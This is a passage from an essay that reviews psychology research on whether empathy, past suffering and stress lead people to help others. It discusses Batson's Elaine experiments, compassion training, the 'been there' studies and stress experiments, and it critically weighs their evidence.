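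### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues at the University of Kansas ran such a test in 1981. Each of 44 women watched a screen on which a student called Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks during a memory task. Elaine was actually acting on a videotape. After the second of ten rounds, she said that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place.

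Half the women knew that they could leave after two rounds if they refused, while the other half expected to have to watch all ten. Each woman had also read a questionnaire, supposedly Elaine's, that showed values and interests either very like her own or very unlike them. Batson expected the women who saw Elaine as similar to feel empathic concern, and those who saw her as dissimilar to feel mostly personal distress.

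| | Women who helped when leaving was easy | Women who helped when leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Elaine seemed similar | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

A woman who only wants to end her own discomfort can do so by leaving, so she should help less when leaving is easy. An easy exit shouldn't reduce help from a woman who wants Elaine's pain to end, because the shocks will continue after she leaves. The women who saw an Elaine unlike themselves helped less when leaving was easy, but those who saw an Elaine similar to themselves did not.

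Similarity might have changed more than the women's feelings. In a second experiment, the team therefore kept Elaine the same for all 48 women and gave them a dummy pill. Those told it would make them feel warm and sensitive put their tenderness towards Elaine down to the pill and took the rest of what they felt to be distress. Those told it would make them uneasy took their real reaction to be concern. When leaving was easy, 33 per cent of the women who thought they felt mainly distress helped, compared with 83 per cent of those who thought they felt mainly concern.

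Each group had only 11 or 12 women, so one different decision would have changed a group's percentage by eight or nine points. But Miho Toi and Batson found much the same pattern in 1982 with 84 students and a different kind of help. The students listened to an interview with Carol, who had broken both legs in a car accident and needed someone to go through her lecture notes with her. Some tried to imagine how Carol felt, and others concentrated on the broadcast. Among those who concentrated on the broadcast, 76 per cent offered to help if they expected to see Carol in class the next week, but only 33 per cent if she would be studying at home. Among those who imagined her feelings, the figures were 81 and 71 per cent.

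Batson's team also found a limit to this concern. In a 1983 experiment they described the shocks as clearly painful, and even people who had reported mostly concern for the victim now helped less when they could easily leave. Concern for another person seems to stop leading people to help when helping requires a large enough sacrifice, which is a problem for step 5.

### Sadness, oneness and the motive for helping

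Batson used these results to defend the empathy-altruism hypothesis, that empathic concern produces altruistic motivation. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) define altruistic motivation by its ultimate goal of benefiting the person one feels empathy for. By this definition, someone who helps in order to feel better is acting egoistically, however much good she does. In his essay for the National Humanities Center, *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson contrasts his view with that of La Rochefoucauld, who thought that even the most disinterested love is a bargain from which we expect to profit.

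The social psychologist Robert Cialdini tried twice to find a selfish motive behind empathic helping. In 1987, he and his colleagues argued that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. Leaving the room doesn't cure sadness, so empathic people would help even when leaving was easy. In their version of the Elaine experiment, people told to empathise were no more helpful than others if they first received unexpected money or praise. In a second experiment, empathic people helped less when they believed that a drug, actually a placebo, had temporarily stopped their mood from changing, so that helping couldn't cheer them up.

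Batson's team replied in 1989 with three experiments in which some participants expected something, such as a film, to lift their mood soon whether or not they helped. If they had wanted only to feel better, they could have waited for it, but those who felt strong empathy still helped.

A related worry is that a person can leave the room and keep thinking about the victim. Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe they would soon forget what they had heard about a person in need. Those who felt strong empathy offered help whether or not they expected to forget.

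Cialdini, Brown and colleagues raised a second, more fundamental objection in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997). They granted that Batson had produced evidence against several selfish motives, including guilt, shame and fear of disapproval. But he had tested these motives one at a time in different situations, and ruling out guilt in one experiment does not rule out sadness in that experiment. They also proposed a selfish motive he had not excluded. They argued that when we take another person's point of view, we come to see part of ourselves in that person. If so, we help them partly to help ourselves.

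In one study, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a relative had just lost their flat. The students chose how much they would help, with options ranging from doing nothing to giving the person an apartment guide to taking them in. They also rated their concern for the person and their sense of "oneness" with them. Concern no longer predicted help once the researchers took oneness into account, and two further studies gave the same result.

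This evidence is weaker than it looks. The students only said what they would do and did not actually have to share a flat. People also feel both more concern and more oneness towards a sister than towards a stranger, and when two measures rise together, it is easy to attribute an effect to the wrong one in a statistical analysis. Batson's team replied the same year with experiments in which students heard about a young woman in trouble who attended either their own university or a rival one. Empathy increased help in both cases, and measures of merging between self and other did not explain the increase. Jon Maner and colleagues, including Cialdini, answered in 2002 that concern still did not predict help after they accounted for oneness and negative feelings.

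The two sides still disagree. In a 2010 review, the philosophers Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder judged that Batson's experiments had made real progress but had not settled whether people are ever altruistic. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (2021) returned to the Elaine experiment and proposed that when Elaine seemed similar to the women, they helped her because they identified with her as a member of their own group.

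The reasoning behind the shared-vulnerability claim fails at step 4 whether Cialdini or Batson is right, because both sides accept that witnesses who are merely distressed often leave when they can. If Cialdini is right, the witnesses who stay don't show care in the full sense either, because they don't value the other person's welfare for its own sake. Even if Batson is right, the women helped reliably only when Elaine seemed to be like them.

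### Training people to feel with others, or for them

Batson inferred people's motives from the choices they made in his experiments. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and their colleagues instead tried to change what people felt. They drew on earlier brain studies of long-term meditators, including Buddhist monks. According to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, those studies helped researchers distinguish empathy from compassion.

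Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues compared 28 women who took a one-day compassion course with 30 who learned a memory technique (*Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, 2013). The compassion group imagined someone they loved, such as a child, and concentrated on the warmth they felt. They then tried to extend that warmth to themselves, a neutral person, someone in difficulty and finally strangers. Before and after the training, the women watched silent news and documentary clips in a scanner, with half of the clips showing people in distress.

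Before training, the distressing clips made the women feel bad and activated the anterior insula and cingulate cortex. The compassion group later reported more positive feelings, even while watching people suffer. They also had more activity than the memory group in regions that researchers associate with reward and affection, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex.

The follow-up, *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), reports on a group of women who took both kinds of training. They first practised sharing other people's suffering. Afterwards the clips upset them more, and the insula and cingulate cortex responded more strongly. They then took the compassion course, which reversed the rise in negative feeling, increased positive feeling and engaged a separate set of brain regions. So a person can respond to suffering without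 feeling much distress herself, and practice at sharing pain may increase that distress.

Both studies have serious weaknesses. All the participants were women, and in the second study compassion training always came after empathy training. In the first study, the researchers encouraged the women to use what they had learned while rating the second set of clips, so the compassion group knew which feelings they were supposed to report. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* notes that the second study did not assign women to groups at random, and that those who practised more did not change more.

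Stricter trials have found smaller or less consistent effects. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, randomly assigned 57 people to four weeks of compassion meditation, a placebo they believed was a compassion-enhancing hormone, or repeated exposure to stories of people suffering. Meditation increased the response of the medial orbitofrontal cortex compared with exposure alone, but the difference from placebo was clear only by a looser statistical standard. In a larger project, *Differential benefits of mental training types* found that a course on warmth and care raised compassion more than courses on attention or perspective taking did. But the size of the effect depended on the order of the courses, and one group that began with the care course did not improve significantly more than untrained people. *Boosting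 Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* (2023) reported that app-based training increased self-compassion slightly more than compassion for others.

Most of these studies recorded feelings and brain activity, so they don't establish that anyone became more helpful. An exception is *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (2011), from the same laboratory as Klimecki's work. Players guided a figure through a maze towards treasure and could use up their own keys to open gates for another player. Women who had taken a day of compassion training became more helpful than women who had trained their memory. The stakes were tiny, but players did have to give up something of their own to help.

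Training may also affect whether people look. *Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training* compared compassion training with training in reappraisal, which means reinterpreting an upsetting scene. People who looked longer at suffering after compassion training had weaker responses in the right anterior insula and nearby cortex, while those who looked longer after reappraisal training had stronger responses. People trained in compassion may find it easier to keep looking because the sight upsets them less.

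### Paying to spare someone pain

FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2015), in *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, tested concern and distress against the chance to keep money. Each participant had £20 and could keep up to £1 on each of 20 trials. The more they kept, the stronger the shock to a person they had met earlier, whose reactions they then watched on video. The videos were prerecorded, but participants believed they were live. At the end, a random multiplier could raise the money they had kept to as much as £200. Participants could leave at any time without losing their hourly pay.

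On average, people kept £12.71. Those who scored higher for empathic concern on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index gave up more (*r* = 0.53), while scores for personal distress were only weakly correlated with the amount given up (*r* = 0.16). This fits Batson's account, but the study can't show that concern matters more than distress, because only 17 people's results counted. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8 for concern and from about −0.4 to 0.6 for distress.

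It also contains evidence that distress can lead to help. When participants felt worse after watching a shock, they tended to choose a milder one on the next trial, although people who are easily upset in general weren't more generous. The participants controlled the shocks, so making them milder was a direct way to feel better.

*Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) studied people who report feeling others' pain in their own bodies. When they could donate money to weaken another person's shocks, their donations rose more steeply with that person's pain than ordinary people's donations did. Feeling another's pain can evidently make help more sensitive to need, at least when the experimenter provides a way to help and keeps the victim in view.

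### Declining to empathise

Outside the laboratory, people have more control over what they see. Daryl Cameron and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, let people choose whether to empathise. On each trial, participants picked one of two decks of cards, both showing photographs of people, such as refugee children. With one deck, they had to feel what the person felt and describe it. With the other, they only had to describe outward features, such as age and sex.

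Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants chose empathy over the alternative only about 35 per cent of the time. Empathy cost them no money, and neither option helped anyone. They also tended to avoid it when the people in the pictures were happy, so a wish to escape sadness can't be the whole explanation. They found empathy harder than the alternative and thought they were worse at it. When the researchers told some participants that they were very good at empathising, those participants no longer avoided it.

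Looking at strangers' photographs is a dull task, and people may try harder when someone in front of them needs help. William McAuliffe and colleagues reported in a 2020 meta-analysis that people who heard about someone in distress felt less concern if researchers told them to stay objective, but no more than usual if told to imagine the person's feelings. So concern may come fairly readily once people are paying attention. Cameron's participants, however, were choosing whether to pay that kind of attention, and a witness usually makes this choice before anyone can measure her response.

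### Doctors and nurses who can't leave

Health workers see suffering every day and can't walk away without leaving their jobs, but some withdraw emotionally. Burnout typically involves exhaustion and a detached, impersonal attitude towards patients. If sharing distress wears people out, the most empathetic staff should burn out most.

In a 2017 review by Helen Wilkinson and colleagues, eight of ten studies found that health professionals with more empathy had less burnout. Cairns, Isham and Zachariae (2024) combined studies of medical students and found a weak negative relationship between empathy and burnout. These correlations do not show which comes first. Empathy may protect people from burnout, or burnt-out people may stop empathising. Overwork can also cause burnout in someone whose patients never upset her.

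The type of empathy appears to matter. Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Jean Decety surveyed more than 7,000 doctors in 2013. Doctors who reported more personal distress and more trouble identifying their own feelings (alexithymia) also reported more burnout and secondary trauma, whereas those with more empathic concern got more satisfaction from caring for people. This survey was also taken at one time, so distress may be a symptom of burnout as well as a cause, but the pattern fits Klimecki's training studies.

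### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom drew on the training research in *Against Empathy* (2016), where "empathy" means affective sharing. He compares it to a spotlight because it draws our attention to one child in a well and away from thousands of others. Empathy also favours people who resemble us and exhausts those who feel it most. Bloom recommends compassion guided by reason instead. A paramedic at a crash needs to want the driver to live, but she will work better if she doesn't share his panic.

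Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, has been one of empathy's main defenders. In *The War for Kindness* (2019), he uses the word broadly, to include understanding and concern as well as shared feeling, and argues that people can learn to direct their empathy. For example, a person who feels little for distant strangers can choose to listen to their stories. On this view, the biases Bloom describes are habits people can change, and by giving up on shared feeling they would lose something that often leads to concern.

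Part of this disagreement is about what "empathy" means. The evidence supports Bloom's claim that sharing pain and wanting to relieve it are separable, and that the wish to relieve it better predicts who will stay when leaving is easy. It gives less support to the idea that compassion is easier than empathy. In *Caring Is Costly* (2022), Julian Scheffer, Cameron and Michael Inzlicht found that people also avoided compassion when they had the choice, and rated it as more mentally taxing than empathy. They avoided it less when the person was close to them. The mirror-pain results suggest that shared feeling may make people more responsive to how much someone is suffering, and reasoning might not have this effect as quickly.

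### Ending the discomfort without helping

An agent that wants only to end the discomfort it feels at another's distress has no particular reason to help. Its discomfort depends on what it perceives, not directly on how the other is doing, so it can look away instead. James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman observed shoppers doing this in a 2017 study of a supermarket at Christmas. When Salvation Army collectors asked people aloud to give, donations rose sharply, but many shoppers walked to another door to avoid being asked. When collectors stood at both main doors, more people gave.

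A witness upset by another's distress may also try to stop the signal. A baby's cry is so unpleasant that it gets most parents out of bed, but in a Dutch survey published in 2004, about 6 per cent of parents of six-month-olds admitted that they had slapped, shaken or smothered their baby at least once because of its crying. Some of them may have harmed the child because they couldn't bear the sound. A gentler way to get relief is to dull one's own response to the distress, as paracetamol seems to do.

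Witnesses can also relieve their own distress by moving the sufferer out of sight. A town council that moves rough sleepers out of the shopping streets spares its residents an upsetting sight, but the people it moves are as cold as before. If the only aim is to stop feeling bad about them, moving them works as well as housing them and costs much less.

Making the agent share distress more intensely would not solve the problem, since that would give it an equally strong reason to help or to do any of these other things. Removing the alternatives works better, as Batson's team found when they made women watch all ten rounds. But someone has to keep every alternative unavailable, and even then four of the eleven women who saw an Elaine unlike themselves watched instead of helping.

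## People who have suffered

People who have been through the same trouble as someone else may be less likely to turn away. If the woman at the bus stop had once spent a winter sleeping rough, she would hardly need to imagine what the shivering man feels. The shared-vulnerability claim therefore seems to predict that hardship makes people care more.

Everyone is vulnerable, but people who have suffered hardship have also experienced their needs going unmet. That experience gives them more to draw on at step 2 of the chain and perhaps a stronger reaction at step 3. Aristotle would have expected hardship to have this effect only if it stopped short of utter ruin.

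### Altruism born of suffering

Suffering can leave people depressed, mistrustful or violent, and psychologists have mostly studied this damage. Ervin Staub and Johanna Vollhardt proposed that suffering can also make people more helpful, and called this altruism born of suffering. In *Altruism born of suffering and prosocial behavior following adverse life events*, Vollhardt accepts that kindness usually grows out of good experiences, but argues that suffering can also strengthen people's motivation to help disadvantaged people, including those outside their own group.

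Staub survived the Holocaust as a child in Budapest, partly because other people protected his family. He and Vollhardt argued in 2008 that victims are more likely to become helpers if someone helped them at the time, if they managed to help themselves or others, or if they later received support, affection and a chance to heal. Without such experiences, they may come to see other people as dangerous.

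Several of these conditions are acts of care by someone else. A survivor who becomes kind because a neighbour hid her learnt kindness partly from the neighbour. The theory explains how care passes from one person to another better than it explains how suffering alone could produce care, so it supports only the modest version of the claim.

In *Inclusive altruism born of suffering*, Vollhardt and Staub (2011) linked past adversity to more helpful attitudes and behaviour towards disadvantaged outsiders, including tsunami victims. In their second study, empathy and weaker in-group bias accounted for the link, but personal distress did not. This fits the evidence that concern predicts helping better than distress does.

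### More hardship, more compassion

In *Suffering and Compassion*, Lim and DeSteno (2016) asked 224 American adults about past misfortunes, including illness, violence, bereavement and disaster. People who had suffered more severely described themselves as more compassionate (a standardised coefficient of 0.36). At the end of the study, participants could give up to $1 of their $1.50 fee to the Red Cross. Those whose compassion was one standard deviation above average gave about 25 cents more than those one standard deviation below.

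In the second study, each of 51 students watched an actor posing as another student. He said he felt ill and was then given 45 minutes of tedious problems to solve. He agreed to stay, although he had a doctor's appointment in less than an hour. The students could take over some of his work or leave by an exit where nobody would see them, and 16 of them helped. Severe adversity again went with a more compassionate disposition (0.51), and students who felt more compassion for the man worked longer to help him.

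The evidence that hardship itself leads to help is weaker than it looks from these figures. The published model links hardship to empathy, empathy to a compassionate disposition, that disposition to compassion for the sick man, and that compassion to help. If each of the four links had a strength of 0.4, for example, the overall link between hardship and help would have a strength of only about 0.03 (0.4⁴). The students also described their dispositions the day after the experiment, so having helped may have led some of them to describe themselves as more compassionate. And because hardship wasn't assigned at random, some other difference between people could explain both the hardship and the compassion.

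Timing seems to matter too. People whose adversity was more recent reported slightly less empathic concern (*r* = −0.19) and perspective taking (*r* = −0.18). Lim and DeSteno suggest that people in the middle of a crisis are often preoccupied with their own suffering. But *Investigating the role of adversity and benevolence beliefs* (2024) describes research in which people who had recently been through something bad reported more daily helping than others did.

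Both findings could be true if people in trouble help one another before they feel much concern. *Helping People in Times of Need Cultivates Empathy Over Time* (2026) proposes and tests a similar idea, that people who face more difficulties help others to secure support for themselves later, and that the helping then builds empathy. If so, people may learn to care by helping, and the chain would have some of its steps in the wrong order.

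### Eight children instead of one

People often feel no more compassion for a crowd of victims than for a single one, an effect known as psychic numbing. In a 2020 paper reporting four experiments, Lim and DeSteno found that people who had lived through more adversity resisted this effect and believed more strongly that they could make a difference.

When the researchers strengthened this belief in people who had known little adversity, those people felt as much compassion for a group of eight children as people with a history of adversity did, according to Arithmetic of Compassion's *How Life Adversity Can Make Us Resistant to Psychic Numbing* (2019).

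This fits poorly with the shared-vulnerability claim. The survivors apparently felt for the eight children because they believed they could help, which is closer to feeling capable than to feeling vulnerable. People can also acquire that belief without suffering. Emma Young, who covered the research for the British Psychological Society, quotes Lim and DeSteno's suggestion that volunteers in disaster relief or with terminally ill patients may develop it.

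The two psychologists later proposed another motive in *Guilt underlies compassion among those who have suffered adversity* (2023). People who know what needing help is like may feel guilty about leaving someone else without it. That guilt would lead them to help others, but it brings back Batson and Cialdini's dispute about whether people help for selfish reasons.

### Trauma in childhood

*Elevated empathy in adults following childhood trauma* (Greenberg, Baron-Cohen and colleagues, 2018) compared adults who reported a traumatic event in childhood with adults who reported none. Across several samples and questionnaires, the first group reported more empathy on average. The samples came from the general population, not from clinics.

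Smaller studies complicate this result. In a survey of 228 adults, most of them women, *Increased empathic distress in adults is associated with higher levels of childhood maltreatment* (Benz, Dimitroff and colleagues, 2023) found that those who reported more maltreatment were more distressed by other people's troubles. *Adverse Childhood Experiences* (Cerqueira and Almeida, 2023) found the opposite of Greenberg's result among 92 adults. Those with more childhood adversity reported less empathy and more alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings.

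A person can score higher on some measures of empathy because she feels more personal distress, not more concern. A 2013 meta-analysis by Nicola Luke and Robin Banerjee found that maltreated children tended to be worse than other children at recognising and understanding emotions. Trauma could therefore leave someone more upset by other people's distress and less able to tell what those people are feeling.

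### Having had the same experience

Having had the same problem the other person has now may matter more than general hardship. Batson and colleagues (1996) tested this in *I've Been There, Too*. Participants watched someone of their own sex receive mild but uncomfortable electric shocks, which some of them had already felt themselves. Having felt the shocks increased empathy among the women but not among the men. In a second study, volunteers read about a teenager's upsetting experience, such as bad acne. Again, a similar past experience increased empathy only among the women.

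Self-simulation should work for both sexes, so its defenders need to explain why the men's experience made no difference. Perhaps the men felt more but wouldn't admit it, or perhaps they assumed the other man would cope with the shocks because they had. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

Shared experience also seems to increase concern more than understanding. In 2010, Sara Hodges and colleagues showed 60 women videos of new mothers talking about their experiences. Twenty of the viewers had just had their first baby, 20 were pregnant with their first and 20 had never been mothers. The closer a viewer's experience was to the speaker's, the more concern she felt. The speakers also thought the responses of viewers with closer experience were more empathic. But viewers who were mothers were no better at working out what the speakers had been thinking and feeling, and they tended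 to project their own experiences onto the speakers.

In a survey of 400 Americans described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), 80 per cent said that a similar past experience makes someone better at understanding another person's emotions. But Jacob Israelashvili, who ran the survey with colleagues, has also reported that people who feel similar to a speaker can be worse at recognising the speaker's negative emotions.

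A new mother who found the first weeks lonely may assume that another mother is lonely when she is bored or frightened. People who had never felt pain made a different mistake: they underestimated how much accidents hurt when they had few clues to go on. Some experience of a need probably helps people see that something is wrong, but vivid memories of their own case can mislead them about the details.

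### People who came through it

Suppose a third passenger at the bus stop waited through a colder night last winter and didn't complain. He may wonder why the shivering man didn't bring a coat.

In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) ran five studies of how people who have endured a hardship react to others who struggle with it. The first took place at a "polar plunge" near Chicago, where people jump into icy water in March. All 54 participants read about Pat, who was determined to take part but found the cold unbearable and went home. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the story either before their own plunge or up to a week afterwards. Those who had already plunged felt less compassion for Pat and more contempt.

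Two later studies asked people about unemployment and bullying. In each study, participants rated their compassion from 1 to 7.

| Hardship | What the person in the story did | Compassion from people who had come through it | Compassion from people who had not experienced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy plunge | Went home without going in | 3.54 | 4.60 |
| Unemployment | Gave up looking for work and sold drugs | 4.36 | 4.78 |
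| Bullying | Attacked the bullies and other students | 4.89 | 5.43 |
| Bullying | Went on putting up with it | 5.98 | 5.68 |

People who had been bullied felt less compassion than others for the bullied boy who lashed out. They felt slightly more for the boy who endured it, though that difference was not statistically significant. In another story, where the same violence came from grief for a dead sibling, a history of being bullied made no clear difference to compassion. So the former victims were harder on people who failed to cope with something they themselves had survived, not on failure in general.

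Ruttan and colleagues explain this by the hot-cold empathy gap, the tendency of people who are calm to underestimate how strongly hunger, pain or fear affects behaviour. A man may remember that his divorce was the worst time of his life but be unable to bring back the feeling. Because the feeling has faded and he knows he got through it, the divorce seems easier than it was. In the unemployment study, people who had found work again thought unemployment was easier to overcome, and this belief partly explained their lower compassion.

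To check whether the participants had simply learned that the ordeal was easy, the researchers gave some of 135 students a tiring 20-minute memory test, then told them about an employee who gave up halfway through the same test. Students who judged the employee while still tired rated his competence at 54 out of 100, compared with 42 from students who had taken the test a week earlier and 47 from students who had never taken it. Both groups that had taken the test knew what it was like, so knowledge alone can't explain the difference between their ratings.

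These results are weaker than they look. In the test and unemployment studies, the main analysis compared people who had come through the hardship with the average of two other groups, those who had never faced it and those still in it. The people still in it were the most sympathetic and account for much of the difference. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the gap between those who had come through the hardship and those who had never faced it would not have been statistically significant on its own in either study. The plunge and bullying studies compared those two groups directly. But in the plunge study, the comparison group was about to jump into icy water and probably nervous, which may have made them unusually sympathetic to Pat.

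Two of the stories also mix failure with wrongdoing. A man who sells drugs and a boy who injures bystanders have harmed other people, so judging them harshly is not quite the same as lacking compassion for their suffering. The former victims were also harsher only by comparison, since their average of 4.89 was still above the middle of the scale.

Few people seem to expect this hardness. When the researchers asked another 112 people which of two teachers would punish the violent boy more leniently, 99 chose the one who had overcome bullying as a teenager over the one who had never been bullied.

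### Generosity after war

War makes many people suffer, including people who would never volunteer for a psychology experiment. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), the economist Michal Bauer and colleagues brought together nearly 20 studies, with surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more violence tended to take a larger part in community life and behave more prosocially towards people around them, sometimes years after the war.

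Violence is rarely random, and armies may attack villages that were already well organised, so victims may have differed from other people beforehand. This is less of a problem in northern Uganda, where rebels abducted young people fairly indiscriminately. Christopher Blattman reported in 2009 that young men who had returned from abduction were more likely to vote and to become community leaders than those the rebels had not taken.

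But voting and joining a committee aren't care, and much of the added generosity may go only to people's own group. In a 2014 study, Bauer and other colleagues asked people in Georgia and Sierra Leone to divide rewards with anonymous partners. Those most affected by war shared more equally with members of their own group but not with outsiders. The effect was clearest in people who had lived through the war between about the ages of 7 and 20. The 2016 synthesis found only some indication of such a bias across studies, but it warned that more cooperation within a group need not make peace with other groups more likely.

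The effect isn't universal, even within a community. After the civil war in Tajikistan, Alessandra Cassar, Pauline Grosjean and Sam Whitt found lower trust among people exposed to violence, especially where neighbours had been on opposite sides. Charlotte Fiedler's 2023 review of research on war and social cohesion was also less encouraging than Bauer's, particularly about trust.

This seems to contradict Vollhardt and Staub's finding that people who have suffered are less biased towards their own group. But victims of a distant tsunami are not rivals and have done nothing that needs forgiving. People who have suffered may extend their concern to strangers who have also suffered, but not to the group that hurt them. *Childhood adversity and later life prosocial behavior*, an interview study of older Irish people, describes a narrower version of this, in which survivors of abuse in institutions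 often directed their help towards other institutional survivors. One said of counsellors without that background that "most of the time, people don't get us".

Some of the kindness that researchers attribute to having suffered may come from having been among people who needed help. After Cyclone Pam struck Vanuatu in 2015, Tom Vardy and Quentin Atkinson found that people who had seen others in distress were more generous in a sharing game, whereas those whose own property was more badly damaged were less generous. Most disasters involve both experiences, and most questionnaires about adversity combine them.

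### Unreliable memories and missing people

Most of this research relies on people's own accounts of what happened to them and how they have changed. In 2019, Jessie Baldwin and colleagues combined studies that recorded maltreatment during childhood and later asked the same people about it. More than half of those with a record did not report maltreatment as adults, and more than half of the adults who reported it had no record. Studies that rely on memory are therefore largely about different people from studies that rely on records.

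Accounts of personal growth are no more reliable. Psychologists use the term post-traumatic growth for positive change after a crisis, and some questionnaires ask people directly whether they have become more compassionate as a result. In 2009, Patricia Frazier and colleagues tested such reports with students who had completed questionnaires before and after a traumatic event. The growth the students reported was largely unrelated to the change in their answers.

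Judith Mangelsdorf, Michael Eid and Maike Luhmann avoided this problem in a 2019 meta-analysis of 122 studies that followed people over time. People tended to report better relationships, higher self-esteem and a greater sense of mastery after major events, whether the events were happy or painful. In most studies with a control group, people who had not been through the event changed about as much. Good relationships aren't the same as concern for others, but these results are a reason to doubt that suffering is especially likely to improve people.

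Samples can also mislead because some people are missing from them. People whom hardship has made bitter or withdrawn are less likely to answer a survey about empathy, and those who were hurt worst may be in hospital, in prison or dead. This makes suffering look more beneficial than it is. Lim and DeSteno point to a bias in the other direction. Many studies of trauma recruit people who are already in treatment or whose misfortune happened less than two years ago, so they miss those who have had time to recover.

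### When suffering makes people kinder or harder

Someone in the first months after a loss may have little attention to spare for others, and someone who recovered long ago may have forgotten how bad it was. Concern seems most likely in people who have recovered enough to look beyond themselves but still remember struggling. Support probably helps, as Staub and Vollhardt argue, although there is less evidence for the conditions they propose than for the link between adversity and compassion.

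Whether people who have suffered feel more for others may depend most on what they conclude from having coped. Participants in both Lim and DeSteno's and Ruttan's research had been vulnerable and come through. Lim and DeSteno's apparently took their past as evidence that they could help, and felt more for eight children in need. Ruttan's took theirs as evidence that others should cope too, and felt less for those who didn't. Similarly, someone who was bullied and remembers a teacher stepping in has a reason to step in for others, but someone who remembers only enduring it may expect the next child to do the same.

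## People who are hungry, stressed or short of resources

At step 5 of the chain, the woman at the bus stop gives the shivering man her coat although she is cold herself.

People who are hungry, exhausted or in pain have to weigh another person's need against their own, unlike someone who slept rough years ago and can now act on that memory in comfort. Researchers have studied this by frightening volunteers, keeping them awake or making them skip breakfast, and then watching how they treat other people.

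### Stress

The traditional account of stress is that a threatened animal fights or runs away. In 2000, the psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues proposed that females of many species more often "tend and befriend". *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* (2014) describes this as caring for offspring and connecting with other members of the species.

Taylor expected men under stress mainly to fight or flee, so *The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity* (von Dawans and Heinrichs, 2012) tested 67 men. About half gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of judges, while the others read aloud quietly and did easy counting. The men then played games for money with strangers who had done neither task. In one game, a man could keep 30 points or split them equally with the stranger. In another, he could accept 14 points each or trust the stranger, who could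 make them both better off or keep everything.

The stressed men trusted more (*d* = 0.62), repaid trust more often (*d* = 0.60) and shared more (*d* = 0.57). They were no more likely to punish unfair offers or to gamble, so stress had not simply made them reckless.

The sacrifice was tiny, because 15 points were worth less than 40 Swiss centimes. It's also unclear how the test made the men more generous. Those who released more cortisol, a stress hormone, or felt more stressed did not behave more prosocially than the rest, although stressed men with faster heartbeats did.

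Later experiments have had conflicting results. In *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress*, stressed people gave away an average of 37 tokens and unstressed people gave away 29. *Acute social and physical stress interact to influence social behavior* reports that people who either faced judgement or put a hand in cold water tended to become less prosocial, but people who did both were about as prosocial as those who did neither.

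*Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?* (Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm, 2022) combined 23 studies with 2,197 participants and found almost no difference in how prosocial stressed and unstressed people were (−0.06 of a standard deviation). A 2024 meta-analysis by Chrusciel and colleagues did not find that stress consistently made people more or less prosocial. An average near zero can mean that stress has little effect, or that it makes some people kinder and others more selfish.

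Most of these studies used economic games, in which helping takes no effort. In *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* (Forbes, Aydogan and colleagues, 2024), 91 men had to work for the money. On each trial, a man could rest and receive one credit, or squeeze a handle to earn up to ten. On half the trials, the credits went to the next participant, whom he never met. When the work was fairly easy, unstressed men worked about as readily for the other man as for themselves, but stressed men favoured themselves. The stressed men could still squeeze as hard as the others, so they weren't just too weak to help.

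At the higher levels of effort, stress made no clear difference to whom the men preferred to work for. This is odd, because if stress makes people less willing to sacrifice, its effect should grow with the sacrifice. Perhaps even the unstressed men put themselves first when the work was hard.

Stress may also exaggerate whatever concern a person already has. Forbes and colleagues found that feeling stressed was linked to doing less work for the other man, mainly among men who were more selfish to begin with. This pattern appeared only when the researchers used the men's own ratings of their stress, not when they compared the stressed group with the unstressed one. *Navigating Stress* (2026) describes an experiment in which stress made people with high empathic concern more generous and people with low concern more self-centred.

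### Stress caused by a stranger

In 2015, Loren Martin, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues at McGill University studied how stress caused by another individual affects the sharing of pain, first in mice and then in students.

A mouse writhes when researchers inject dilute acid into its belly. *Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research* reports that two cagemates writhe more when they are in pain together, but two strangers do not. Strangers also writhed more when researchers gave them metyrapone, a drug that blocks the production of stress hormones.

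The students put a hand in painfully cold water for 30 seconds and rated the pain, first alone and then beside someone doing the same. Friends felt more pain together than alone, but strangers didn't. According to Live Science's *'Stranger Danger' Makes People Less Empathetic*, strangers also had higher cortisol. Students who had taken metyrapone winced more when they saw a stranger's hand go into the water. Strangers who had first played the video game *Rock Band* together responded much as if they had taken the drug.

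Mogil said in a statement from McGill University that empathy "appears to work exactly the same way in mice and people". That goes too far, because people's empathy depends so much on what they know and believe. The stress explanation is also incomplete for mice. *Prelimbic cortex glucocorticoid receptors regulate the stress-mediated inhibition of pain contagion* (2020) confirmed that metyrapone makes strangers writhe more, but found no more stress hormone in the blood of mice paired with strangers than in mice paired with cagemates or tested alone. If stress keeps strangers from sharing pain, it doesn't do so just by raising the hormone's level.

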